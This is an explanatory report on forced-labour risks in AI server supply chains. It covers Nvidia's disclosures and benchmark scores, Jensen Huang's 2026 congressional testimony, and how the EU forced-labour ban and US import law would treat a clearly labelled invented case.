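Nvidia also publishes an annual statement on forced labour. Its *2024 Forced Labor, Human Trafficking, and Child Labor Statement* (2024) describes its actions in the year to January 2024, and its *2025 Forced Labor, Human Trafficking, and Child Labor Statement* (2025) covers the following year in five pages. Laws on such statements can be undemanding. Britain's Modern Slavery Act, for example, requires large companies to publish a statement but lets them report that they have taken no steps against slavery or human trafficking.

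To trace the minerals in its 2016 products, Nvidia identified its suppliers and component makers and asked each for a list of the smelters and refiners that processed the metal in its parts, according to its *Conflict Minerals Report*. If the answers give Nvidia reason to believe that newly mined metal may have come from Congo or its neighbours, it must investigate the source further and report on that work, according to a later filing. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, signed its *Form SD* (2025), the cover document for that year's conflict-minerals report.

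In its minerals policy, Nvidia tells suppliers to use "conformant or active" smelters. Under the Responsible Minerals Initiative's scheme, a conformant smelter has passed an audit, while an active one has agreed to an audit but not completed it. Nvidia's suppliers can therefore buy from a smelter that hasn't passed. Even a pass doesn't prove that the metal is conflict-free, as the tantalum case showed.

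| Part of the supply chain | What Nvidia's published process provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic suppliers | Factory audits | Workers may not speak freely |
| Companies between them and the smelter | Smelter lists passed up through suppliers | The lists say nothing about factory workers |
| Smelters and refiners | Audit status | An active smelter may not have passed |
| Mines | Country of origin, where the smelter can give it | Smuggled ore can have valid papers |

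Nvidia may be able to name a smelter five steps away without knowing who made the capacitors two or three steps away. This is partly because the law makes companies ask about four metals but not about capacitor factories. Nvidia's engineers and purchasing staff probably know much more about component makers than the company publishes, because they need that information to build a working server, but they may never have used it to look for forced labour.

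### How Nvidia scored

KnowTheChain's 2025 benchmark compares how Nvidia and its peers address forced labour in their supply chains. It assessed the 45 largest companies in information and communications technology between June and December 2024 and gave them an average score of 20 out of 100, according to Computing's *Tech industry is failing to root out forced labour in supply chains* (2025).

Nvidia scored 11, close to Panasonic's 10 and the chip designer Qualcomm's 14. Only Samsung (61), Hewlett Packard Enterprise (53) and Cisco (51) scored above 50, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. KnowTheChain's parent organisation, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, named Nvidia among dozens of firms that fail to meet even the most basic expectations of due diligence.

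Nvidia scored higher in 2020, with 31, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NVIDIA Corporation*. KnowTheChain has revised its criteria since then, so the fall doesn't prove that Nvidia now does less.

Nvidia does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 score. In a separate response about the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, Nvidia said it was committed to keeping its supply chain "free from any form of forced labor" and to following all import restrictions, but it did not explain how it checks whether it is meeting these commitments.

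The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2025 KnowTheChain ICT Benchmark* (2025) gave the industry an average score of 33 out of 100 for traceability and transparency, somewhat higher than for most other topics. Yet only 27% of the companies (about 12) disclosed even part of their list of first-tier suppliers, and only 9% (about four) disclosed the full list.

Supplier lists let people outside the company connect a factory to its customers. A union that learns a factory is withholding workers' passports can look up its customers and write to them. But a list of first-tier suppliers would not always be enough. A full list from Amazon, for example, would at best have named Accton, not Gianta, the Taiwanese factory that supplied Accton.

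### A server maker and a server buyer

HPE makes servers, including some with Nvidia's processors, and its score was nearly five times Nvidia's. This is good evidence that HPE tells the public more about how it looks for forced labour. It doesn't show that the workers who make HPE's products are treated better, because some of the same chip and component factories supply both companies.

Amazon buys huge numbers of servers and designs some of its own hardware. Its first search still found no connection to Gianta, although investigators had already given it the factory's name. Finding such a factory without being given its name is much harder.

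A server maker is usually closer to the makers of circuit boards and power supplies than a cloud company is, while Nvidia deals directly with the chip factories. Each could supply information the others lack. For example, an HPE audit of a power-supply factory would be useful to Amazon if HPE shared it.

A disclosure score is most useful for judging whether outsiders can check a company's claims. It doesn't measure how many workers are in debt, because the researchers mainly assess what companies publish and do, and don't inspect every factory. A company with good lawyers and a large sustainability department could score well while its auditors missed debt bondage, and one with no coerced workers could score badly because it published little. The first case seems more common in an industry with such long supply chains, but the scores can't show whether it is.

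They can also lag behind events. The researchers finished in December 2024, so the benchmark can't reflect anything a company has changed since then.

### What Huang told Congress

On 1 December 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath. They asked mainly about chips smuggled to China and Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Reports soon spread that he had also denied any personal knowledge of forced labour in Xinjiang.

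The best source for this is a statement that John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), issued that evening. In the statement, published as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he said Huang had claimed to have "no knowledge of the CCP's genocide in Xinjiang". He added that the government there uses forced labour and "reeducation" camps. The wording is Moolenaar's, and it is unclear from the statement whether Huang was asked about forced labour or only about genocide.

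*Jensen Huang’s Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs*, an article in the Substack newsletter Kashgar Times (2026), reports that Huang claimed "zero personal knowledge" of forced labour programmes, camps or genocide. It links to Moolenaar's statement, which doesn't contain that phrase. Most of the article is about Chinese police using Nvidia's chips for surveillance, which is a separate matter.

On 4 December, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP released the 253-page transcript of Jensen Huang's interview. None of the 13 highlights in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) concerns forced labour. The Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) comes closest, summarising Huang as saying he would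 sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale was legal, but that answer concerns customers rather than suppliers. The claim that he denied knowing about forced labour is plausible, but the committees' summaries don't establish it.

Even if Huang did say it, his ignorance would not show that Nvidia was unaware. Its reply about the Uyghur law shows that somebody at the company knew about the issue. Nvidia's head of sustainability updates the full board every year, according to the sustainability report. Huang is a director as well as chief executive, so even if the updates never mentioned Xinjiang, they gave the company a regular opportunity to tell him.

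The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in Huang's testimony. Such answers are hard to test without documents. In the Flick trial after the war, a manager was unsure whether he had learned of some prisoners, but he had initialled a letter about them. Nobody has produced a comparable document about Huang and forced labour, and he is not accused of using forced labour. But investigators would learn more about what Nvidia knew from its audit reports and internal messages than from his memory. Huang also testified that he routinely deleted his messages, so the company's other records matter more.

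Under the US import ban, customs can stop a server that contains parts from a listed company, even if nobody at Nvidia has heard of that company.

### How urgent orders weaken a check

Auditors check whether a factory follows the rules, but the buyer's own orders can make the rules hard to follow. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers on 48-hour weeks, or 48,000 hours of labour a week. A customer suddenly wants 30% more, so the factory needs 62,400 hours. The industry code normally limits the working week to 60 hours, so even if everyone worked the maximum, the factory would be 2,400 hours short.

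The manager could refuse the order, break the limit or hire more people. Recruiting from abroad takes time, and a hurried manager has less reason to ask what the recruits paid for their jobs. He could also send the extra work to a subcontractor, where 50 people on normal hours could do it. The audited factory's timesheets would then show hours within the limit, and the buyer might not know the other workplace exists.

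The heavy overtime in Taiwan's factories fits this account, though workers' debts may also explain it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *KnowTheChain ICT Benchmark 2025 Purchasing Practices* has clearer evidence about the buyers. It reports that companies averaged 5 out of 100 for purchasing practices and that 84% scored zero. The roughly seven companies that scored any points must have averaged only around 32. Prices matter as well as deadlines, because a supplier needs enough money from an order to pay adequate wages.

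Scarcity also weakens a buyer's threat to drop suppliers that fail audits. That threat worked for the buyer that Amengual and Distelhorst studied, but it is credible only if the buyer can go elsewhere. Nvidia depends on TSMC for its processors, and just three companies make most of the memory. If one of these suppliers failed an audit, Nvidia could hardly stop buying from it during an AI boom.

Nvidia also has leverage over its suppliers, because they badly want its orders. It could offer longer forecasts and better prices to those that repay workers' recruitment fees, without threatening to leave any supplier. It could also ask them to require the same of their own suppliers. Makers of simpler products such as drill bits are easier to replace than TSMC, but most are too far down the supply chain for Nvidia to deal with directly.

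None of this evidence shows that an Nvidia order caused forced labour at a particular factory. To test that, an investigator would need to compare the dates of rush orders with timesheets and with records of recruitment and subcontracting. Buyers and factories hold those records but rarely publish them.

### Tracing customers and tracing suppliers

Congress has pressed Nvidia much harder about where its chips go than about where their parts come from. Huang testified again on 3 December, this time to the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) opens with the chairman, Tim Scott, demanding answers about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and Chinese developers who use American chips remotely. He also told Nvidia to preserve its records.

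US export rules can require a seller to get a licence before shipping an advanced chip, so the seller has to ask about the buyer first. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and in 2025 put the company on a "no sell" list, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Huang testified that the visits had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims and that he didn't know why Nvidia had stopped the sales. Megaspeed, which is under investigation, denies wrongdoing.

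These checks have much the same weakness as factory audits. A visitor can count the servers in a data centre but may not learn who is using them remotely or where they will be next month. Huang also couldn't recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Despite strict rules about customers, the chief executive evidently does not have a clear picture of them.

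No comparable American rule requires Nvidia to trace every part before selling a server. The conflict-minerals law covers only four metals. The Uyghur law is severe once customs suspects a shipment, which gives importers a strong reason to trace their parts in advance. But officers examine only some of what arrives, so an importer that has never traced its capacitors may bring in servers for years without having to explain where the capacitors came from.

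This difference is partly practical, because tracking every processor in a rack is feasible but tracking every small part is much harder. Huang told the House that chips pass through so many companies on the way to a data centre that there are "too many points of leakages". The same problem is far worse for parts coming from suppliers, which may cost a few cents and pass through several factories before they reach the rack.

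Political priorities also matter. Moolenaar and his fellow chairman, Brian Mast, called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. In his statement about the interview, Moolenaar said Huang should have known about forced labour in Xinjiang but did not ask Nvidia to trace its suppliers.

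## The European Union's ban: how an AI server would be investigated

From 14 December 2027, a company that sells AI servers in the European Union may have to tell investigators who made the parts. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024) bans the sale and export of products made with forced labour. The ban covers forced labour in any amount and at any stage, from mining the ore to assembling the rack. The definition of forced labour comes from the ILO's 1930 convention. For state-imposed forced labour, the regulation also draws on a later convention, which forbids governments from using forced labour for purposes such as political education or economic development.

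The ban covers every seller and exporter, whatever its size. Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026) notes that this includes companies with no office in the EU. But the authorities can't order a company to withdraw products that have reached their end users, and the regulation counts businesses as end users. A server already running in a cloud company's data centre would therefore normally stay there. The ban applies to goods, so it probably doesn't affect a European firm that rents computing power from a data centre in Texas.

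National authorities investigate forced labour inside their own countries, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates it outside the EU. Most parts of an AI server come from outside the EU, so the Commission would handle most cases about them.

### What the Commission has published

The start date has not changed, and the European Commission plans to open its online channel for complaints that day. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* explains that the ban will also cover products and components made before then. A server sold in 2028 could therefore fall under the ban because it contains a capacitor made with forced labour in 2026.

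The Commission published its guidelines on 26 June 2026, along with a web portal. The guidelines aren't binding, but Covington expects the Commission to follow them closely in its own cases (*European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines*, 2026). They allow the Commission to investigate a single component, a product series or everything from one factory. They also treat state-imposed forced labour as a likely priority, because it usually affects many people.

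The Commission must also publish a database of forced-labour risks by region and product. It was due on 14 June 2026 but had not appeared by July, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026). The Commission's page *Which products and areas are at risk of forced labour?* now describes the database in the present tense, so it may have been published since. The database can't name companies, but it must identify sectors and regions where there is reliable evidence of state-imposed forced labour. An entry for electronics parts from Xinjiang, for example, would help the Commission decide which complaints to pursue.

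### An invented server, from complaint to decision

The companies and documents in this example are invented. A Dutch distributor has imported 400 AI servers from Taiwan at €250,000 each. It has delivered 300 to data centres and is storing the other 100 in a warehouse in Rotterdam. The power supplies come from Thailand, and each server may contain two four-cent capacitors from a factory in Xinjiang.

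A human rights group sends the Commission two documents. One is a two-year-old article in a Chinese state newspaper, which reports that officials placed 60 Uyghur workers at the capacitor factory. The other is a shipping record showing that the factory sold capacitors to the Thai power-supply maker.

| Step | Deadline | Evidence or permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | None for the Commission's assessment | Reasons and evidence that aren't plainly incomplete, unfounded or in bad faith |
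| First questions | 30 working days for the distributor to answer, then 30 for the Commission to decide whether to go on | A "substantiated concern" |
| Investigation | Notice within 3 working days, then 30 to 60 for the distributor to send information, with extensions possible | No further threshold |
| Inspection abroad | None | Consent from the company and no objection from the government |
| Decision | 9 months from the start of the investigation, as a target | Proof that forced labour went into the product and that the distributor sold it in the EU or exported it |
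| Compliance | At least 30 working days | Compliance with the order |
| Review | 30 working days for the Commission to answer a request | New and substantial information that the product complies |

The complaint would probably pass the first check, but the Commission might not pursue it. The Commission has to weigh the scale and severity of the suspected forced labour, the volume of goods and the suspect part's share of the final product. State involvement would count in favour of an investigation, but the capacitors cost eight cents in a €250,000 server, so their small share would count against one.

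If the Commission goes ahead, it asks the distributor what it has done to find and prevent forced labour. It can skip these questions if they might prompt a company to hide evidence. To continue, the Commission needs a substantiated concern, which the regulation defines as a "reasonable indication based on objective, factual and verifiable information" that forced labour is likely. The article and the shipping record might be enough to meet that definition.

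The distributor could end the case at this stage by fixing the problem, since the guidelines allow the Commission to give a company time to do so and then drop the case. For instance, a company could repay workers' recruitment fees at a factory in Taiwan. When a state imposes the labour, leaving the supplier may be the only option under the guidelines, so the distributor might ask the Thai company to stop using the capacitors.

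Otherwise the Commission opens a full investigation and asks for records such as parts lists, invoices and supply chain maps. It can also interview anyone who consents, including former workers who have left China.

If the Commission sent its first questions in mid-February 2028 and each stage took the full normal time, the investigation would begin in mid-May. The decision would follow in mid-February 2029, and the distributor would have until about the end of March to comply. The nine months between the start of the investigation and the decision are only a target, so it could take longer.

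The regulation doesn't stop sales before the decision, so the distributor could still deliver the 100 servers from Rotterdam. Once they reached the data centres, the Commission couldn't order their withdrawal, and its decision would mainly affect later shipments. Because Nvidia updates its products yearly, the distributor may no longer be selling the same model by 2029. A decision about every product containing the factory's capacitors would stay useful for longer than one about a single server model.

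If the Commission finds a violation, it drafts a decision to ban the product. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft, and a large enough majority can block it, so a ban on Chinese goods is partly a political decision. If the committee doesn't block it, the Commission bans the product, and the distributor has to withdraw and dispose of any stock that hasn't reached end users.

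The regulation lets companies replace an offending part where possible, so the distributor wouldn't have to scrap whole servers. If new power supplies cost €2,000 per server, fixing all 100 would cost €200,000, compared with €25 million for the servers themselves. The distributor would still have to show that the replacements contained no capacitors from the factory.

The Commission can also let a company store banned goods instead of destroying them if disposal would disrupt a strategically important supply chain. AI servers could well qualify. But the company would have to end the forced labour behind those goods before it could sell them, and switching suppliers wouldn't count. If the labour is imposed by a state programme in Xinjiang, replacing the part is much more realistic than ending the forced labour.

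The regulation provides for penalties only if a company disobeys the order, not for having sold the servers before the decision. Member states set the amounts and have until 14 December 2026 to notify the Commission of their rules. One penalty model in the guidelines goes up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Covington.

Customs officers become involved only after a decision. If they find a shipment that the decision may cover, they hold the goods and alert the national authority. If the other import formalities are complete, they must release ordinary goods after four working days unless the authority asks them to keep holding them. The servers would be hard to find because customs declarations usually don't name the manufacturer or its suppliers, but the Commission can require importers of selected products to provide those names.

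### When a government refuses access

Commission inspectors can't enter the Xinjiang factory without the company's consent, and the Chinese government can also veto the visit, as it probably would. Even if it allowed the visit, the inspectors might learn no more from the workers than Volkswagen's auditors did in Urumqi.

If a company or public authority refuses without a valid justification to provide information, misleads the Commission or otherwise obstructs it, the regulation lets the Commission decide on the basis of "any other facts available", so a government can't end an investigation just by refusing to cooperate.

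The scope of this rule is less clear. China could argue that it was exercising its right to object to an inspection, not obstructing one. A Chinese company could say that China's 2026 rules on collecting supply-chain information prevented it from answering, and the regulation doesn't specify whether foreign law counts as a valid justification. The Commission would have a good reply to both arguments, because the rule covers situations in which it couldn't gather the evidence, and obstruction is only the main example, but a court may have to settle the question.

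The Commission would still need verifiable evidence of forced labour. It could start with the newspaper article and add research on labour transfers in the region, official job-placement notices and interviews with former residents. The guidelines allow indirect and circumstantial evidence. In *Shaping the Implementation of the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026), Global Rights Compliance had urged the Commission to accept secondary evidence where investigators can't work freely. In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Joint civil society and trade union letter on the Forced Labour Portal* (2026), unions and campaign groups later welcomed the broad range of evidence the guidelines allow.

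China's refusal wouldn't help show that the capacitors were in the Dutch distributor's servers. The Thai power-supply maker may be the only one that knows. If it doesn't sell in the EU itself, it isn't one of the "economic operators" whose refusal the rule specifically mentions. The Commission could still argue that the evidence was unavailable, but it would have to connect the capacitors to the servers in some other way.

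### The same two documents in the United States

Even with the two documents, nobody has shown that the 60 workers were coerced or that the factory's capacitors are in these servers.

American law would presume the first point against the importer, so the newspaper article would hardly matter. On the second point, the shipping record might be enough for customs to detain the servers, and the importer would then have to show that they didn't contain the capacitors. In the EU, the Commission has to prove both points, and the distributor can keep selling the servers during the investigation.

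| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Were the workers coerced? | The law presumes so, because the factory is in Xinjiang | The Commission must prove it |
| Are the capacitors in the server? | The importer must show they aren't, once customs detains it | The Commission must prove they are |
| What happens to the server meanwhile? | Customs can hold it | The distributor can sell it |
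| What if nobody can find out? | The server stays out | The server stays on sale |

The EU result depends on the distributor's cooperation. If it withheld its records, the Commission could rely on the other facts available, and the outcome might be closer to the American one.

When evidence is thin, the American system can keep out goods made without forced labour, while the EU's can let in goods made with it. In an invented example, 100 shipments have equally thin evidence, and 40 of them contain capacitors made with forced labour. If half of the 60 innocent importers can produce complete records, the American system releases 30 shipments and keeps out 70, including 30 innocent ones. If the Commission can't prove any of the cases, the EU lets in all 100. Both kinds of mistake are likely in practice because a four-cent part is hard to trace.

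The best argument for the American approach is that companies can get records that outsiders can't. During the EU negotiations, Anti-Slavery International (2023) similarly argued that people who file complaints shouldn't have to meet a high standard of evidence, because companies hold much of the information. The European Parliament wanted to put the burden of proof on companies in high-risk cases, but the final law kept it on the authorities, as the Commission had proposed. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU acknowledged the administrative burden this would create.

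The EU's approach is fairer to an importer whose goods were made without forced labour but whose supplier has lost a batch record. It also applies the same terms to forced labour anywhere, while the strongest American presumption covers Xinjiang and listed companies. A complaint about debt bondage at a factory in Taiwan could be easier for the Commission to prove, because investigators can speak to the workers privately. For Xinjiang, though, the American rule is much more likely to keep the goods out.

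Euronews' *US tariff threats over forced labour 'unjustified', Commission says* (June 2026) reported that the Commission objected to American plans for tariffs over forced labour. The EU had already passed its ban, but nobody had yet tested whether the Commission could win a case under it.

### What companies must already know

Neither the ban nor its guidelines legally require companies to investigate their suppliers in advance, though Jones Day asks whether the guidelines amount to "mandatory due diligence in disguise". A distributor that has never traced its capacitors would still have only six weeks to answer the Commission's first questions.

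A separate law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, does require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU adopted it in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026 in a package to simplify its rules for business. Chambers' *Forced Labour Ban* points out that the package didn't cover the forced-labour ban.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Directive after the cuts |
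|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Companies from outside the EU | More than €450 million in turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

Member states have until July 2028 to write the amended directive into national law. Companies must first identify the general areas where abuses are most likely and most serious, then examine those areas in depth. They don't have to map every supplier. They should avoid asking business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees for information they can reasonably get elsewhere.

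The largest AI hardware firms still fall within the directive. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and the German chipmaker Infineon are far above both thresholds. Amazon is well above the threshold for foreign companies, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise very probably is too. Nvidia is probably covered, but this depends on how much of its turnover counts as European, because it sells many of its chips through assemblers in Asia.

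The original directive would have covered Siltronic, a Munich company that makes silicon wafers for chips. After the cuts, Siltronic falls just below the new thresholds, with roughly 4,400 employees and €1.4 billion in sales in 2024. The forced-labour ban still applies to it, as it does to smaller companies generally, according to Mondaq's *The EU Forced Labour Regulation*.

Supporters of the cuts say that the original rules would have made European companies less competitive and given their suppliers too many questionnaires to answer. A parts maker with 200 employees might have had to answer similar questions from dozens of customers. The largest companies also have the most money to investigate and the most influence over suppliers. The supporters' argument has some merit, because a factory that uses forced labour is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

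Opponents reply that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk in its supply chain. A medium-sized importer may buy directly from a factory that a cloud company has never heard of. The cuts also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims could sue companies for failing in their duties, leaving more to national law. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the package, but the finding did not address whether the cuts were a good idea.

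The stronger objection for AI hardware is that the ban starts 19 months before the directive's duties, so the first investigations will involve companies that no EU-wide due diligence law yet requires to trace their parts. Practitioners and academics are already urging the EU not to delay its guidance on the directive any further, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*. The Commission has the burden of proof, so it needs companies to have kept the records that connect a capacitor to a server. Fewer questionnaires may do little harm to workers, but without batch records a case could be impossible to prove.
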